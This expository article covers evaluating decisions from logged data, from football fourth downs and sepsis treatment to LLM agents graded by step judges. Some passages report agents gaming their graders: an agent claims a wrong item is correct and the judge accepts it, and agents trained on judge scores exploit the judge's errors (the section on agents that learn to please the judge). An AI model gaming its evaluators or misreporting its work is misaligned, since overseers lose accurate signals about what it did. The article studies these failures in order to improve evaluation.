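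In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) used the first quarters of 732 professional football games to estimate the value of 101 situations, mostly first downs at different places on the field. A situation's value is the average number of points the team scores before the next situation, minus any the opponent scores, plus the value of that next situation. That next value is subtracted instead if the opponent then has the ball. A solver does a similar calculation, but with known probabilities instead of averages from records.

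A team two yards from the opponent's goal line can kick a field goal or try for a touchdown. A field goal is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points after allowing for the kickoff that follows. A touchdown is worth 6.4 points by the same measure, and teams score one about three times in seven from there. A failed attempt leaves the opponent pinned against its own goal line, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. Trying for the touchdown is therefore worth about 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6 points, more than the field goal, but teams in Romer's sample kicked all nine times they were in this position.

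Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where Romer's estimates favored going for it. Teams went for it so rarely that Romer had to use third-down plays to estimate how often they would succeed. This substitution assumes that third-down and fourth-down plays go about equally well.

Later analysts switched from expected points to the chance of winning, which is what teams care about but is harder to estimate. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) fitted a model of win probability to seasons from 2006 to 2021. They had 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result.

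They measured the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They drew games at random from the records, allowing repeats, and resampled the drives (a team's spells with the ball) within each game. They then refitted the model and repeated the process 101 times. If a recommendation depends on chance features of the records, it will vary across the refitted models.

In one 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind and needed three yards on fourth down. A widely followed public model rated going for it a "strong" choice that added 3.6 percentage points to their chance of winning. Brill and colleagues' model put the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4 to 5. Going for it was the better choice in 56% of the refitted models, and a field goal was better in the other 44%.

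A recommendation counted as confident if at least 83% of the refitted models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had confident recommendations and 27% had uncertain ones. The size of the estimated gain was an imperfect guide to confidence, since about a fifth of the recommendations with gains below one percentage point were still confident.

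Brill and colleagues argue that analysts should not penalize coaches for decisions where the better choice is uncertain. When the better choice was clear, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time if they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time if they should have gone for it. Romer's main conclusion therefore holds even without the uncertain decisions.

The intervals are still too narrow, because a bootstrap measures the error from limited records but not from a wrong model. The two models' estimates for the Patriots differed by 2.5 points, which is more than the estimated gain on many plays. Public records also leave out the play a coach had in mind and round the distance to whole yards. A coach with an unusually reliable short-yardage play may be right to go for it when the model's estimates favor a kick.

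### The AI Clinician

Unrecorded facts matter more in medicine, where doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient looks. Suppose a hospital treats 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. A high dose cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it in 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

| Dose | Deaths among severe cases | Deaths among mild cases | Recorded death rate | Death rate if every patient got this dose |
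|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 33% | 22.5% |
| Low | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% | 30% |

If the records leave out severity, the better treatment looks almost twice as deadly. Importance weighting gives the same wrong death rates, 33% and 18%, and data from more patients wouldn't correct them. Severity is a *confounder* here because it affects both the choice of treatment and the result.

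*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn how to treat patients from past records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are unclear.

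*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with doctors, reports that the program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. The program divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 groups. Five levels of each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The program estimated from the records how each action moved patients between groups, then used dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest expected 90-day survival.

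Komorowski and colleagues reported that the value of the program's choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given the doses the program recommended.

Several months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had shown why both kinds of evidence can mislead. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team were among the coauthors. They trained a similar policy on patients from the same database and tested the evaluation methods:

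- Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical.
- By one weighted estimate, never treating anyone came out best. Only patients who had received neither treatment kept any weight, and they were less ill to begin with.
- Mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the learned policy, but the same pattern appeared for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose often just identifies a very sick patient.
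- Sorting patients into 100 groups from a different random starting point changed most of the recommendations. Only 26% of them agreed with the first run, and with 200 groups only 14% did.

The last result shows the risk of grouping similar situations so that they recur in the records. Large groups mix patients who need different treatment, while small groups contain too few records of each action to estimate its value.

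Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' policy, and argued that the program's own score could be biased in the same way. They also questioned the four-hour blocks and the quality of the data.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their work was a proof of concept, not a device ready for patients. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but said this can't explain their result, because their program recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They acknowledged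 that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimator may be biased.

The reply shows that the program did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical. In 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which is enough to estimate its immediate effects but not to find many patients whose whole treatment matched. Even if doctors had followed the advice half the time in every group, only about one patient in 8,000 would match for 13 blocks in a row. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that simulating the doctors' policy in their model gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. That is a good check of the model for the treatments doctors usually gave, but not for a policy that departs from them.

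Better learning algorithms have not solved the evaluation problem. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents a policy for treating sepsis but reports no off-policy score, because a policy that withheld treatment from critical patients could score very well. In a September 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao finds that most studies across healthcare still rely on past records and that few test a policy on new patients. Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimators, along with the effective sample size and uncertainty intervals, and treating a good score on past data as an early result rather than evidence of better care.

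### Running an agent in a learned simulator

A complete log of an AI agent contains every confounder, which medical records may lack, because a language model's choice depends only on the text it has read and on chance. But developers often run agents at the setting that always picks the most likely word, so the logs contain no examples of the alternatives. Long attempts also make the importance weights unusable. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of models whose weights range over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

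ADWM is a simulator trained on an old agent's records, and the new agent acts inside it. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. After the agent acts, the simulator starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages until it has a plausible next observation. An adapter converts this into a form the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of the simulator predict the score and when the task ends. The estimate is the average score over many simulated attempts.

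ADWM also steers each new observation toward ones that make the agent's later actions more likely. This can distort the simulation, because a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. The paper's proof that steering can reproduce the new agent's true behavior leaves out a step that importance weighting requires, which is dividing by the old policy's probabilities. Steering still improved the rankings in practice.

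Liu and colleagues tested the simulator on question answering (HotpotQA), science experiments in a text game (ScienceWorld), household chores (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop). They made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then compared the simulator's ranking of the versions with their ranking in real runs. The simulator's rank correlation averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match, while that of ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61.

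This is an easy test, because more random actions usually make an agent worse. In the five comparisons that used versions of a single agent, guessing that less randomness is better gives an average correlation of about 0.93 with the published real scores, against 0.82 for the simulator. The sixth comparison, which mixed versions of two agents, is more informative, but its correlation of 0.81 had a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.

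The estimated scores themselves were far too high:

| Agent | Real score, no random actions | Simulated | Real score, all random actions | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

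An ALFWorld agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded in the actual environment, but the simulator gave it a score of 0.778. The gap between that agent and the one with no random actions was 0.25 in the actual environment and 0.014 in the simulator. Two likely reasons for the high scores are that Liu and colleagues repeated successful attempts five times in the training data and that they scored each simulated attempt by the highest value it reached.

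The rankings were also unstable. For the third ALFWorld version, repeating the simulation with different random numbers gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00. The simulator's error on held-out records did not reliably predict how accurate its estimates would be, so an evaluator needs some real runs to decide whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking agents in the simulator first and saving real runs for the best or closest ones. Grading a single decision this way would be much harder, because changing one decision usually affects the score less than replacing every action does.

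### When to leave a decision ungraded

An evaluator who estimates values from records should report a range for the difference between two actions, and call a choice a mistake only if the range excludes zero. Suppose past agents succeeded in 120 of 200 repairs after editing the page code and in 11 of 15 after editing the rating code. Editing the rating code had a success rate 13 percentage points higher, but the range within two standard errors of that difference is −11 to +37 points. Because this range includes zero, the evaluator should not grade an agent's choice to edit the page code.

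A narrow range is not enough if the records have other faults. The decision should also go ungraded if:

- the old policy rarely or never took one of the actions in similar situations
- reasonable changes to the model or to the grouping of situations reverse the result
- an unrecorded fact could plausibly explain both the choice and the outcome

The evaluator should report the share of decisions it didn't grade, since an agent could look good only because its hardest choices were left out. It should also estimate the values from records separate from the decisions being graded, for the reason given in "How do value estimates take luck out of a match result?"

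If too many decisions go ungraded, the evaluator can collect better records. Zhao describes *micro-randomized trials*, in which a health app randomly decides, many times per person, whether to send a message. The developer of an AI agent could randomize low-risk choices in the same way, for example by having the agent take a sensible alternative 10% of the time and recording that probability. The records would then include every alternative, and no single changed decision would need a weight above 10.

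## Can people or models grade each step reliably?

People and language models can pick out many clear errors in an agent's work, but there is little evidence that either can tell how much a bad decision lowered the agent's expected result. In *AgentProcessBench*, the largest human-labeled test of this for agents that use tools, the best model agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps and correctly located the first error in 65.8% of attempts. Those labels are themselves opinions, and researchers have rarely checked step judges against exact action values.

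### What a step judge reads

Step judges differ in their instructions, how much of the agent's record they see, and the labels or scale they use. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol rate each action from 0 to 10 before it was carried out, using only the task, the history, the current observation and the number of turns left. In *RLAnything* (2026), the judge of a computer-using agent sees a summary of earlier actions and the two latest screenshots, and may answer only 1 or −1. The judges in AgentProcessBench read the whole attempt, including how it ended. DynSTEER judges the stretches between checkpoints, because Shi and colleagues argue that single steps lack context and that judging a whole attempt obscures where things went wrong.

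The grader may be a person, a general language model given a prompt, or a process reward model. A process reward model is trained to reproduce labels, so the meaning of its scores depends on where those labels came from. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains one to predict the agent's chance of finishing the task after a given action, which is an action value that assumes the same agent takes the remaining steps. A model trained on human labels predicts human approval, which can be low for a clumsy step that still leaves the agent likely to succeed.

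### A thousand attempts labeled by hand

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks by five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. The tasks involved answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), researching on the web (GAIA), calling software tools (BFCL) and serving customers (τ²-Bench). Trained annotators gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

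- +1 (helpful): the step is correct and moves the task forward.
- 0 (neutral): the step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be down.
- −1 (harmful): the step is wrong or sets the task back, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

An error also affects later steps, because every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes them diverge from decision loss. Suppose an agent books a nonrefundable, unchangeable flight for the wrong day, then books a hotel to match. The hotel booking gets −1 because it depends on the mistake. But with the flight already booked, a matching hotel may be the best choice left. In that case, the hotel booking has a decision loss of zero,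 and a solver would count the loss only once, at the flight booking.

Two annotators labeled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.767 implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, mainly because most steps are helpful. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion.

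Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three language models, because pilot studies had shown that people often disagreed about the harder tasks. Two people who read the same suggestions may agree more often even when the suggestions are wrong. However, the final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not simply copy them.

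As a check, a separate group relabeled 100 attempts without seeing the models' suggested labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. But disagreement was about 50% higher than in the original labeling (15.9% against 10.9%), and the check can't show whether the suggestions had made annotators more accurate or just more alike. It also didn't test the effect of the official solutions. These may contain facts the agent couldn't have known, and a label that relies on such facts is a clairvoyant grade.

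Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. Here are five of them, along with a rule that labels every step +1, whose score we can estimate from the published share of each label:

| Judge | Steps labeled as people did | Attempts where it was right about the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
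| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Always +1 | About 63% | – |

Eight of the 20 judges did worse than always answering +1. The last column also gives credit for finding no error in an attempt that had none. On the longest quarter of attempts, the judges' scores in that column fell by 11 to 22 percentage points.

Imperfect step labels can still be useful. DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning, picked one of eight attempts at each GAIA question by predicting which had succeeded. Its picks were right 56.6% of the time, and adding its step labels raised this to 64.2%. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the gain would be only four questions.

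### Quitting early and exploring

Averaging over steps can reward an agent for giving up, and the rule that carries errors forward makes this worse. Suppose two agents each take two good steps, then make the same error and never correct it. If one gives up after step 4, half of its steps count as correct, while only 17% do for the other if it keeps trying until step 12. This helps explain why Qwen3-4B had a fairly high share of correct steps despite the lowest success rate of the five agents.

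Judges also have trouble with exploration. Fan and colleagues analyzed the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B and found that both gave too many +1 labels. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled helpful and sometimes harmful. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge can get nearly all of them wrong and still have a high overall score.

This confusion is understandable because a third search for the same fact can look the same whether it is necessary thoroughness, harmless repetition, or a failure to notice that searching isn't working. A judge reading the finished attempt also sees only what the search found, whereas a solver calculates the search's value by averaging over everything it might have found.

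### Judging whole attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a coarser question, whether an attempt succeeded. Four models made 1,302 attempts at web tasks, and experts labeled each one for success, side effects and repetitive behavior. A second annotator checked some of the attempts and agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own automatic rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. For example, one rule accepted the answer "Acadia National Park" but rejected a full sentence containing it. On two of the benchmarks, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

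The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one task, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge marked this as correct. The judges were even worse at spotting harmful side effects. More than 90% of GPT-4o mini's warnings about them were false. These judges date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

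### Finding the step that caused a failure

A judge may also have to find a failed attempt's *decisive error*, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. Who&When, a common test of this task, contains 184 failed attempts by teams of language-model agents.

*FALAT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in its comparison, named the exact step in 38.8% of attempts by automatically designed teams and 18.9% of attempts by hand-built ones. FALAT's method, which traces how steps depend on one another, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. When it was wrong, it usually picked a step close to the right one.

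The labels themselves may explain some of the errors. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for decisive steps as costly and often ambiguous. A newer test, Who&When Pro, is built by inserting an error into a successful attempt and keeping the result only if the attempt then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known change. But an agent can also fail by chance after the changed step, so one failed run is weak evidence that the inserted error caused the failure. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in Who&When Pro, some attempts have more than one acceptable answer.

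### Checking judges against exact values

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong about what an action is worth. Suppose two judges believe that an agent should always gather information before acting. In the dance troupe's world from *Seen Is Set in Stone*, both would approve of reading the photo of the hall, even under the lock rule, where it is the worst first action. Adding judges who share this belief would make the approval look better supported without making it correct.

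An evaluator can detect this problem by testing judges on tasks with exact values:

1. Take steps from several agents' own attempts, including lucky successes and unlucky failures.
2. Show the judge only what the agent had seen when it acted.
3. Compare the judge's labels with the decision losses, reporting large and small losses separately.
4. Repeat the test with the outcome shown, to measure how much it changes the labels.

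The 60 worlds in *Seen Is Set in Stone* would suit this test because the solver gives a loss for every action, including reading records. Puzzles are another option. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, use solvers to train language models on Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Rush Hour (sliding cars out of the way) and Minesweeper. If N(s) is the smallest number of moves needed to win from situation s, a move that leads to s′ scores

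N(s) − N(s′)

The best move scores +1, a move that makes no progress scores 0, and a harmful move gets a negative score. These scores resemble the three human labels, but the zeros mean different things. In Sokoban and Rush Hour, the score equals 1 minus the decision loss measured in moves, so a score of 0 means the agent wasted a move. Minesweeper is less suitable because the score uses the board that actually resulted, so a lucky guess can score as high as a safe deduction.

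*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) comes close to such a test. Two Gemini models judged 2,046 descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. Each description covered an attempt from some point to its end, and Yu compared the judgments with the reward the simulator gave over the same period. The table shows how often each model correctly identified the better of two attempts, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%.

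| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score each attempt from 0 to 10 | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank a group of attempts | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two attempts directly | 65.2% | 66.0% |

All three methods were close to chance when two attempts were nearly equal. The stronger model was worse at scoring because it gave many attempts the same score, including a 9 for 731 of them.

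Yu's test measures whether judges can tell good outcomes from bad ones, which is easier than valuing an action beforehand. The accuracy figures also partly reflect a mismatch between the judges' instructions and the simulator's scoring. Judges were told to prefer landers that came to rest on the pad, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus if the engines were still firing slightly, so many of the judges' "errors" were reasonable readings of the instructions. A judge should therefore get the same payoff rule that the solver uses.

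Two judges with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness, because the size of their mistakes matters too. In a separate experiment, Yu trained policies on true comparisons after reversing about a quarter of them. With the simpler of two training methods, the final score fell from 262 to 70 when the reversals were random, but only to 258 when they were mostly between nearly equal attempts.

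Zhu and colleagues had exact action values and a language model's step scores for FrozenLake, but used them as alternative training signals instead of checking the model's scores against the exact values. Hebbar and colleagues did test language models on single chess moves, using an engine's labels as the reference.

### Should the judge know the outcome?

People rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, and language models seem to have a related weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias of judge models, meaning they may ignore faulty reasoning when the final answer is right.

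The judges in AgentProcessBench can see the ending and are told to avoid hindsight bias, but that instruction may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which judges drift toward earlier scores they have seen. In the case tested, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

Hiding the outcome from the grader is safer. Zhu and colleagues did this by asking for a score before each action was carried out. *Orchard* (2026) uses a partial version for coding agents. Its judge grades habits, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug, as independently as possible of whether the final tests passed.

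Hiding the outcome also removes useful evidence, since some errors become visible only later. The judge then has to predict where an action will lead, which is the hard part of what a solver computes. Zhu and colleagues found that even GPT-5.6-Sol did not give consistently good training signals across tasks, especially on BFCL. An evaluator can ask the judge for a grade with the outcome hidden, then reveal the outcome and ask again. If the grade changes, the judge should have to cite a fact the agent could have known when it acted.

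*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge whether the attempt succeeded. The judge, a general-purpose model called Jev 1.13, estimates the probability that each step made progress. Adding these estimates to ordinary reinforcement learning raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on shopping tasks in WebShop. The tasks themselves determined success, so the agents had not just learned to get high estimates from the judge. But the estimates may still reflect luck, so good training results don't show that they grade single decisions fairly.

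### Agents that learn to please the judge

An agent trained on a judge's scores learns to do whatever earns high scores. In WebShop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so the judge scored its purchases low and its searches high. Those scores were reasonable, but training on them directly would have taught the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan, Zheng and colleagues noticed this before training, so they compared purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. When they replaced the judge with a handwritten rule, the agent found actions that satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task.

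An agent can learn to exploit a judge's errors while the judge's measured accuracy stays the same. Yu trained a simulated running robot on the scores of a learned judge. The robot improved quickly and then got steadily worse, even though the judge's measured accuracy stayed at about 67%. The accuracy test compared situations, but the robot was exploiting errors in how the judge valued actions.

A judge can also pass a test whose examples don't resemble the attempts it will grade. Yu wanted the spacecraft to land on the left half of the pad, and in a test before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs. But by the end of every training run that used this judge, the spacecraft crashed on every attempt. Early in training, nearly all the attempts were crashes, and the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, which would have helped the judge tell a near-landing from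 a violent impact. After Yu added these details, 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were always correct. The evaluator should test the judge on attempts by the agent it will grade, and test it again as the agent changes.

### Comparing actions and checking facts

The judge may also be weaker than the agent. Like a weak chess engine, it might still rank agents stronger than itself over many steps, but it can't reliably identify a single step as wrong. Even the ranking may fail if the judge and the agent have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

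Comparing two actions can be easier than scoring each separately, since the judge doesn't need to use a scale consistently. In Yu's tests, direct comparison was 8 to 10 points more accurate than separate scoring. But a comparison doesn't show how much better one action is, which matters when losses are rare and large. In one of Yu's examples, a safe action always scores 0, while a risky one scores 1 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20. The risky action wins nine comparisons out of ten, although it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average. The evaluator should therefore also ask for each action's possible results and their probabilities.

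Tools can make up for some of a judge's weakness. A judge that can run the code or query the database doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, but it can still misinterpret what it finds. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. A judge with access to the database confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the judge also received a false note from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and marked it as a failure.
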